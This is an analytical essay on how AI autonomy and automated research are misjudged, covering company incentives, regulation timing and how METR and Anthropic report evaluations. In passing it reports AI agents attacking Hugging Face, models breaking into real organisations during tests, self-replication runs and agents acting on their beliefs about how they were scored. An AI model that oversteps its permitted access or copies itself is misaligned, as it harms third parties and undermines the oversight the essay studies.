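People still cite assessments of AI after newer models have made them outdated. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that this had probably been true when he wrote it, but that AI agents were now close to human performance. On 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the new assessment, but anyone can check the leaderboard. Anyone who still cited his 2025 article to describe current AI would understate what it can do.

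Everyday products also lead people to understate AI autonomy. The subtitle of *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". A person who uses a free chatbot to polish emails sees a system with few tools, little time to work and a human reply after every step. They learn almost nothing from this about thousands of agents running for days with access to a company's computers.

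Outsiders often can't see the strongest models, because companies use them internally before releasing them or never release them. According to Mowshowitz, including recent internal models raised the estimated speedup in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, but he could not have included those models. He did warn readers that forecasters kept underestimating AI and that he "could well be next".

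People easily turn a failed test into a claim about what AI can never do. Salvaggio argued in November that self-improvement faces basic limits, because a system needs a signal of whether its new version is better, and models can't yet provide one reliably. His main example was the shadow evaluations, in which he said the models "failed spectacularly". His argument about signals is serious, and it fits how those agents handled criticism. But two papers by the agents of mid-2026 don't establish whether later models will share the weakness.

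Companies can also gain by playing down risk. In July, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, which served its interest in selling those models. The description may still have been an honest mistake, and the company withdrew it in September.

People who assume companies will hide bad news can also be wrong. In a survey Epoch AI analysed, many forecasters thought developers would be reluctant to report high hacking scores because such scores would bring scrutiny. This was one reason the median forecast for hacking was 20 percentage points too low.

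### Do companies warn of danger in order to sell?

Sceptics often respond to AI companies' warnings by saying that danger is good advertising, because a model that might escape or improve itself sounds powerful and so attracts investors. Salvaggio called the "intelligence explosion" one of the promises of the AI boom, and discussed METR's report on Anthropic alongside the company's stock-market listing. The report appeared two weeks before the shares were due to start trading, and its main finding was likely to interest buyers.

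The timing fits the charge but doesn't prove it, and METR took no payment. Stronger evidence would be internal messages in which executives doubted the dangers they described in public, or warnings that appeared before each fundraising round and stopped afterwards. A company would also look more suspect if it warned only of dangers that made its products look impressive and refused every precaution that cost it money.

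The August survey, however, suggests that Anthropic's staff really do expect very fast progress. This is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join such a company, and Anthropic published the survey itself. According to a post reproduced above Naam's essay, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown similarly ranked AI that can do AI research above making models that sell, though investors might also like to hear that.

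A company's actions are harder to explain as advertising when they make its product worse or embarrass it. Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in AI research, which made the product worse for some customers. A buyer could take the break-ins that the company disclosed as proof of its models' skill, but the company also admitted that the test set-up was faulty and that its own first explanation was wrong, and both admissions reflect badly on it.

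The best check is whether people with nothing to sell find the same thing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had acted against real people and organisations during its own test. Todd found that company leaders' predictions were slightly too high, while most independent forecasters' were too low. If the leaders' predictions were pure salesmanship, they should have been far too high.

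Commercial motives can also lead a company to either overstate or understate its AI's autonomy, since it may want to look powerful to investors and safe to regulators. Critics who explain every alarming statement as marketing and every reassuring one as a cover-up can't use that theory to decide which statements are true, because it fits anything the company says.

Even a proven motive would only make a company's warning weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that some danger is real. An independent expert would warn of it 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to 72%. A company that likes the publicity might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't, so its warning should raise the estimate only to 39%. If the company would give the warning whether or not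 the danger were real, the estimate should stay at 30% rather than fall, because a warning from an unreliable source is not evidence of safety.

This discount applies only to company claims that outsiders can't check. Outsiders can read a published log or repeat an experiment, whoever paid for it. They can't check METR's redacted analysis of bottlenecks, so whether they believe its conclusion depends mostly on whether they trust METR and whether they think Anthropic had reasons beyond the stated one for keeping the analysis private.

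## How does misjudging AI autonomy distort the timing and aim of regulation?

Legislators can't put off a decision until everyone trusts the evidence, because doing nothing is also a decision. A simple rule from decision theory is that acting is worthwhile when the probability of a harm, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, is greater than the loss that acting would cause.

Suppose a regulation would cost $10 billion and prevent a possible loss of $500 billion. It is worth adopting if the chance of that loss is above 2%. If the evidence supports 5% but commentators persuade a government that the chance is 1%, the government will reject a rule it should adopt. If the two figures are swapped, it will adopt a rule it should reject. Raising the government's estimate from 5% to 20% doesn't change whether the rule is worth adopting, though the government may then choose a stricter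 rule than it needs.

Even a government that correctly estimates the probability of a loss can waste money if its rule covers the wrong activity, because the rule will prevent little or none of that loss.

Lawmaking also takes time, and AI systems may change a lot while a bill is pending. METR's original doubling time for time horizons was roughly seven months, and its more recent one is roughly four. Over an 18-month lawmaking delay, time horizons would grow about 6-fold at the first rate and about 23-fold at the second. A legislator who wants a rule in force when time horizons reach some level must therefore start when they are at a sixth of that level, or at a twenty-third. The evidence of danger will look weak then, and people who say so will be describing it correctly. This growth doesn't measure how much more dangerous the systems become, since a 6-fold longer time horizon needn't mean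 six times the risk.

Regulation can take much longer than the eighteen months assumed here. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. The original proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, had no separate rules for such models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

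### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

In March 2025, METR advised the US government on a national plan for AI. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) warned that AI systems were improving at AI research, "in a feedback loop that could be very destabilizing". AI systems already matched the 37th percentile of human experts on METR's own research tasks. METR recommended, among other things, that the government measure how far the leading developers had automated their research and prepare rules on security and internal controls in case it needed them.

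Five months later, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that they had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were close together. His colleague Sriram Krishnan similarly rejected the idea that AGI was imminent.

Sacks was right that the companies were closely matched and that no takeoff had happened. But a close race doesn't show that AI cannot speed up research at all of them. Sacks also treated the lack of a takeoff by August 2025 as a refutation, when it showed only that one had not happened yet. The best-known takeoff scenario of that year, *AI 2027*, was set mostly in 2027. Later evidence also weakens his case, since METR's analysis shows Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast from October 2025, two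 months after his post.

It is much harder to show that the claim delayed any law. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei recalls a 2025 attempt to prevent states from regulating AI while putting no federal law in place. Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times* in June, two months before Sacks's post, so the post can't have caused the attempt. Officials who already opposed regulation may simply have welcomed evidence that seemed to support them.

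If the government had started measuring research automation when METR suggested it, it would have had about 20 months of its own data by November 2026. Instead, the best public evidence came from METR's heavily redacted investigation at a single company.

### Anthropic's calls to slow down

Anthropic aimed its June 2026 warning partly at legislators. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Axios the company wanted them to know about recursive self-improvement before they started hearing about it in earnest. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no cause for concern and said more code written by AI showed only that the technology was helpful.

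Giansiracusa had a point about the code, which is a poor measure of research speed. But he also said, "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't," and this uncertainty doesn't support his lack of concern. Under the decision rule, a government could ignore a harmful speedup only if it thought one very unlikely, and weak evidence for a speedup isn't enough to justify that conclusion.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His plan had three steps:

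1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, as some banks do with their supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

METR's November report largely supported his first reason, although METR dated the start of the speedup to late 2025. But in September, outsiders had to take most of this on trust.

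Amodei's wording also blurred a distinction. In June, Anthropic had reserved "recursive self-improvement" for AI that builds its own successor, which did not yet exist. In September, Amodei used the term for AI's growing contribution to research and said it was "starting to happen" across the industry. A reader who saw both could conclude that AI had passed a milestone over the summer, when the main change was in the definition. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing a legal speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which restores the distinction. A law would need to define "full" precisely, or companies could disagree about whether it already applied to them.

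As part of his second reason, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet as a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack made this more plausible, but the published replication tests used undefended targets, so they provide little support for that timeline.

### Could a slowdown come too early?

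Amodei thought slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Those models couldn't act coherently as agents, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, so nobody could have made good use of the extra time.

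Acting too early does have this drawback. A pause delays the benefits of AI, and a government that has already used one may struggle to win support for another when it would be more useful. But the argument applies only to research on the models themselves. In 2023 governments could have trained inspectors, written reporting rules and decided who would have access to what, none of which requires a dangerous model. Amodei's company would have had to pause too, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

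Anthropic's share-offering documents make its position look less cautious than his essays do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets them to mean that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" of self-improvement, that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so, and that it won't slow down alone.

The decision rule can explain why a company refuses to slow down alone, without assuming bad faith. A company that slows down alone bears the full burden of doing so but prevents only a small part of the harm, because its rivals keep building. If every company slows down, each still bears a burden, but together they prevent far more harm. But the same reasoning gives every company a respectable excuse to carry on, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is using it honestly.

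Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's proposal, which could mean either that they found the danger convincing or that the terms suited them. Karpf's objection is about who should set the pace, so it would still apply if Amodei were right about everything else.

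### A threshold at exactly two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a capability threshold for automated research, and a company can reach it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI to make progress "dramatically" faster, which the policy defines as two years' worth of progress in one year. Before the second condition is met, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what the company wrote about this threshold in the autumn of 2026:

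| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Share prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
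| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries don't contradict each other, because the system card covers one model and the second amendment covers where Anthropic expects its research to go. A commentator could mislead people by quoting either one alone. The determination also doesn't mean that Claude builds its successors without people.

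Others thought the company had reached the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly reached it by 15 July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from the figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July. On 6 November Cotra wrote that, going by METR's public findings and the policy's wording, the company seemed to her to have crossed it by then.

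Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate of the later acceleration had a margin of error far wider than that difference. People who agree about the data can therefore disagree about whether the company has crossed a threshold of exactly 2, and the company makes the final decision.

The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. This is sensible, because the research behind a rise in benchmark scores is already done by the time anyone sees the rise, and a company that waited for the scores would respond later. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it was unable to share.

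Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop development. As Zinner explains, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, meaning "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans to do more security research and regularly test whether its models behave as intended. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Someone who expected the threshold to stop development would have misjudged the policy, even if they had judged the models accurately.

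### Rules for release, risks before release

In June 2026 Amodei compared AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted models to be rigorously tested and their release "blocked or reversed" if they failed. That is a good way to regulate drugs, which rarely harm the public before they are sold, but an AI agent can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The attack on Hugging Face began less than a month after Amodei made the comparison, and most of the agents involved ran on a prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release.

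A release rule would do nothing about such a model, or about a company that uses one internally to speed up its research. It could make matters worse if companies responded by keeping their strongest models in-house, where fewer outsiders could study them. Release is still the right thing to regulate when the danger is that a customer might use the model to make a weapon, but it is a mistake to assume that a rule designed for misuse also covers autonomy.

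The US government made a similar choice in June. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns. The order restricted who could use the models but did not address what Anthropic's agents might do inside the company.

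Policy proposals began to catch up after the July incidents. The first step of Amodei's September plan was embedded evaluators, who would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. His November outline for a law combined these evaluators with risk assessments, audits, the limit on full self-improvement and measures to slow the industry as a whole. METR had asked the government to prepare stronger internal controls 20 months earlier, so the shift didn't require any discovery made in 2026 and probably owed more to the danger no longer being hypothetical.

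European law shows how hard it can be to regulate AI development before release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". *The Next Web* reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests. It is unclear how the Act treats a hacking exercise that was meant to stay in a laboratory but reached real companies. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't apply to the most serious AI incidents so far, even though it is meant to address serious AI risks.

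On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the accord includes protections against systems gaining unauthorised access, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

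The accord was aimed at the right place, since internal controls apply before a model's release. It also came quickly, about eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In that time, the two measures in the delay example would have grown only 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is likely to be when the promise matters most. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

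### What false alarms cost

If a rule is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 2%, a government that adopts it at a 5% risk is acting correctly. But in 19 out of 20 such cases, nothing would have happened even without the rule. Most justified warnings about rare disasters will therefore look like false alarms afterwards, and critics will be able to list them.

Apparent false alarms do damage when they lead people to ignore later warnings. If a government acts on 80% of well-founded warnings, and a run of apparent false alarms cuts that to 40%, each later well-founded warning is half as likely to prompt action. Exaggeration makes this worse by adding avoidable failed predictions. Sacks's post shows an official using supposedly failed predictions to dismiss a whole field of concern. Amodei also writes that people have accused his company of hype and "doomerism" for raising these risks.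 Neither case shows that earlier false alarms changed a vote or a law, and people who oppose regulation for other reasons would probably have found another argument.

By the autumn of 2026, the American public showed no sign of having tired of warnings about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Around eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models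 acting on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow development but not stop it.

These answers don't show support for any particular law about autonomy. Nearly as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. One truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and also brought up the film *Terminator*. A politician who quotes the 64% in favour of a speed limit on self-improvement assumes that everyone who wants AI to slow down has the same reason.

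### Do warnings change what people want?

Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

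This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, because participants were randomly assigned the headlines they read. The AP-NORC results are consistent with it, since people gave both human control and jobs a high priority. But an online experiment measures opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. It can't show the effect of years of warnings, or whether a legislature with room for only one AI bill would address catastrophe rather than discrimination. It is easier for a person to worry about both problems than for a committee to legislate on both. The experiments also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed how people respond to such headlines.

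There is even less evidence that claims about autonomy cause laws. The accord of September 2026 followed METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Amodei's essay and several alarming disclosures. It also came weeks before midterm elections in which data centres had become an issue, when 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The companies that signed it lobby the government and wanted its support for new data centres. Trump opposed slowing development because he feared China would gain an advantage. Any of these could have shaped the accord, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings.

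The order of events suggests that incidents influence officials more than essays do. Anthropic's warning in June led to plans for meetings, whereas the accord came within three months of the July attack. But one sequence of events in one country is weak evidence, and the warnings may have helped officials understand the attack.

### Acting before proof, or waiting for it

Critics of waiting usually understate the case for it. Waiting can be better even when acting immediately would be worth the cost. In the example of the $10 billion rule, if the chance that the danger is real is 4%, acting now has an expected net benefit of $10 billion (4% of $500 billion, minus the cost). But if a government could learn for certain within a year whether the danger is real, it could wait and pay for the rule only if it was needed, which would raise the expected net benefit to $19.6 billion (4% of $490 billion).

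In this example, waiting is better only if a real danger has less than about a 49% chance of causing the harm before the rule takes effect. Lawmakers who wait a year for proof and then need 18 months to legislate have a rule after two and a half years. In that time, the slower measure in the delay example grows about 20-fold and the faster one about 180-fold, so the chance of being too late depends heavily on which trend is right.

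The calculation also assumes that waiting brings a clear answer. METR had far more information about Anthropic than any legislator is likely to get, but it was still unsure how large the speedup was. A government that insists on proof may not get it while the question still matters.

Early action has costs that the example leaves out. A rule written for today's systems may be wrong for the next ones, as the original AI Act was, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. METR acknowledged that holding a clearly harmless system in testing delays its benefits to users. It gave equal attention to the opposite mistake, because the later a developer learns of a dangerous ability, the longer that ability stays unsecured.

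Part of the disagreement goes away if a government separates preparing from restricting. Measuring research automation, securing model weights and training inspectors cost little compared with halting development, and they are useful under most forecasts. Leaving states free to go further also limits the damage from a weak federal law, which is why Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum standard. If a federal law blocked stricter state laws and turned out to be inadequate, Congress would have to start the slow process of legislating again.

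A legislature could also pass strict rules in advance that apply only once AI crosses a stated threshold. Legislators could then do most of the arguing before the danger arrives, without imposing the main restrictions on companies in the meantime. METR's 2025 proposals included rules of this kind. But somebody would have to decide when AI had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's threshold shows how difficult that would be.

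## Which ways of reporting evaluations reduce misjudgement?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version it let METR read. Brinsa describes the central estimate there as just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was probably too high, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in that version.

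Anthropic compared its estimate with the threshold in its safety policy but didn't give the estimate itself. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.1, so the public couldn't tell which was closer to the estimate. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public report's one hint was that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before, which SiliconANGLE noted at the time.

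METR could call the catastrophic risk from the July models low and still think that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, because Anthropic meant the threshold as an early warning. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company was most concerned about a far larger danger, a self-reinforcing process equivalent to scaling up AI by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A journalist could therefore have written either "Anthropic may have crossed AI safety threshold" or "Outside reviewers agree AI risk is low", and each headline would have been accurate but misleading.

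### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

METR had found a different problem with Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer informative because models now passed them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explained why that survey could not support the conclusion.

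The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have ticked that box if they had all put the chance at 40%, and also if they had all put it at 1%.

Five of the staff had at first given a more alarming answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up could reduce the number of alarming answers but not increase it. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate summary was that fifteen people thought the chance was below 50% and one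 had not said.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. A reader who checks only whether the reviewers agreed with the company would miss this. The next model won't have had months of harmless public use when its developer decides how to deploy it, and a survey of this kind would reassure people just as easily about a dangerous model.

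### Stating the conditions and the instruction

Most of the overstatements about replication would have been harder to make if each study's first paragraph had stated who built the targets, what defences they had and what the agent was told to do. Reporting standards are meant to make such details routine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for tests of whether AI can help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers would disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Twenty-three experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies advised on the proposal.

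Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to find gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with the standard and argues for more public detail. Some companies already share details privately with government institutes, but these institutes sometimes have little time for testing before a release. A wider group of experts might also catch mistakes the institutes miss.

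A standard written for weapons knowledge covers only part of what a reader needs to know about autonomy. Nobody will confuse a right answer on a test of chemical knowledge with a decision to build a weapon, but people often take an agent's success at a task as evidence that it decided to do the task. A report on autonomy therefore also needs to include at least the instruction the agent received, preferably word for word. Readers of the Fudan study could then have seen that the agent that copied itself "without explicit instructions" had been asked to keep the system running.

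In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government's industry department (ISED), Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators begin any report with the purpose of the test and the setting in which people should use the result. Evaluators reporting a capability test would then state at the start that it did not measure propensity.

Reports should also give separate numbers for capability and propensity. A single figure for how often Claude Mythos 5 caused harm in hacking exercises would have been of little use, because the rate was about 80% in Anthropic's rebuilt impossible exercise and very low across all the ordinary runs. If evaluators publish both rates, each with a description of the runs it covers, readers can see what is missing when someone quotes only one.

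Publishing this much detail has drawbacks. Some of it could help criminals, and some could spoil the test, since future models may learn about it during training or look it up. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the paper on their own exercise, and their mistaken beliefs about how the exercise was scored influenced what they did. The main points are also harder to find in a long report. *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* points out that a 90-page document can disclose more than a short web page and still be less useful to someone looking for one fact.

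That article also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index had changed some of its criteria and added companies, so the fall may exaggerate the change in developers' behaviour, but it is not evidence that disclosure becomes normal on its own.

### Ranges and the word "low"

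Companies and scientists sometimes worry that the public will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the number was uncertain.

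People shown the uncertainty noticed it, but they trusted the number and its source only slightly less, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This suggests that Anthropic could have written "about 2, and possibly more" in August without losing much trust. The evidence is indirect, because readers may judge a company about to sell shares more harshly than a statistics office. The experiments also measured trust, and readers can trust a number they misunderstand.

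In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people understand the probability phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The IPCC gives these phrases fixed meanings, so "very likely" means a probability above 90%. The researchers asked roughly 11,000 people in 24 countries what the phrases meant in sentences from IPCC reports, and most took "very likely" to mean around 70%. In general, people read the phrases as closer to fifty-fifty than the scientists intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the phrase, people's answers came closer to the intended meaning in all 17 languages tested.

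AI risk reports have the same problem, and their terms lack fixed meanings. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz pointed out that neither term seems to have a strict definition, and said he would have been inclined to say "medium". Nobody can show that any of these words is wrong, because none of them corresponds to a number.

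The missing numbers matter most for rare disasters. On the climate panel's scale, anything under 10% is "very unlikely". If a company used that scale for catastrophes, a 5% chance and a 0.01% chance would get the same label, although the first is 500 times as large. A government applying the decision rule for regulation would treat the two risks very differently.

Anthropic can reasonably object to giving a single number, since its staff disagreed about how likely the dangers of automated research were. But it could publish the range of their estimates. A sentence such as "our researchers' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 5%" (invented figures) would give readers more information than "low" does and commit the company to less.

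A range can also make readers too confident if they don't know which uncertainties it includes. In Palisade's replication study, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy in 29 of 40 runs. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 84%. This range applies to repeats of the same test, but not to harder targets, which could bring the rate down to zero. METR addressed this problem in its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration by reporting the ordinary statistical interval and, separately, the much wider range it got by changing its assumptions.

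### Thresholds and dates

When a company decides what would count as dangerous before it sees its results, it is harder for it to explain them away. In its August report, Anthropic described a test called CoBench, which measures how many of the causes of past problems inside the company a model can find. Anthropic thought a score of 85% would represent a model that could fully substitute for its research staff, and Mowshowitz gives the reported score as 62.8%. With both numbers, a reader can see how far the model fell short of the threshold as well as that it did.

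But the score is useful only with a description of the test. Anthropic had left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so 62.8% is a score on the harder ones. If Anthropic removes more problems as models improve, the score could stay around 60% and never reach the threshold, even while models get much better. A company that announces a threshold should also keep the tasks fixed, or recalculate old scores whenever it changes them.

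Thresholds also encourage people to ask only whether a model is above or below them, which is how 1.97 became "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic could have avoided this by publishing the estimate, its range and the threshold side by side.

Dating a result takes almost no effort. Anthropic published its report on 14 August, but the report covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's review of the section on research followed on 5 November, nearly four months after the cut-off. If time horizons double every 129 days, they grow about 1.8-fold in that time. A November headline that "METR agrees AI risk is low" would have been about the models of mid-July.

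METR's *Frontier Risk Report* handles this well by printing its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, at the top. METR began its review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May, with a similar warning that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

Dates also help readers make sense of numbers that seem to conflict. Mowshowitz mentions two estimates that came before METR's figure of about 1.9: one of "at least" 1.5, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and a later one of about 1.7. The differences may partly reflect real change and partly newer models added to the calculation, but someone who sees all three figures without dates may conclude that none of them is reliable.

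Reports should date their ratings and correct earlier ones that were wrong. In the August report, Anthropic retroactively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". Correcting it publicly was good practice, but people who had quoted the original rating in the intervening six months were unlikely to see the correction.

### What an outside review can and can't add

Outside reviewers can find mistakes that a company has missed or doesn't want to look for. METR's objection to the phrase "none of the participants" is a small example. Anthropic told METR about the missing answer during the review, and METR expected the company to correct its report. METR then published its original review alongside the updated one, so readers could see what the company had got wrong.

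"Reviewed by METR" has meant different things, however. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports on the following terms:

| Review published | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's powers over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research (February report) | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Redact or veto (it used neither) |
| October | Misalignment (August report) | The internal version of the report | Redact or veto (it used neither) |
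| November | Automated research (August report) | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" and state that Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's broader assessment of Anthropic's research in November had to leave out most of the evidence METR found most informative. The October review contained fewer secrets partly because the reviewers had seen less, so judging openness by the amount of redaction can mislead readers.

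A good redaction list therefore covers what the reviewers saw, what they could not publish and which conclusions depend on the unpublished material. METR did this in a table. Readers can then see which conclusions they have to take on trust, though the list doesn't make those conclusions any easier to check. METR also found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to protect.

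Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so instead of publishing everything, the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If faster progress is the danger, that is a safety reason to withhold the details. But withholding them also protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much was withheld for each reason.

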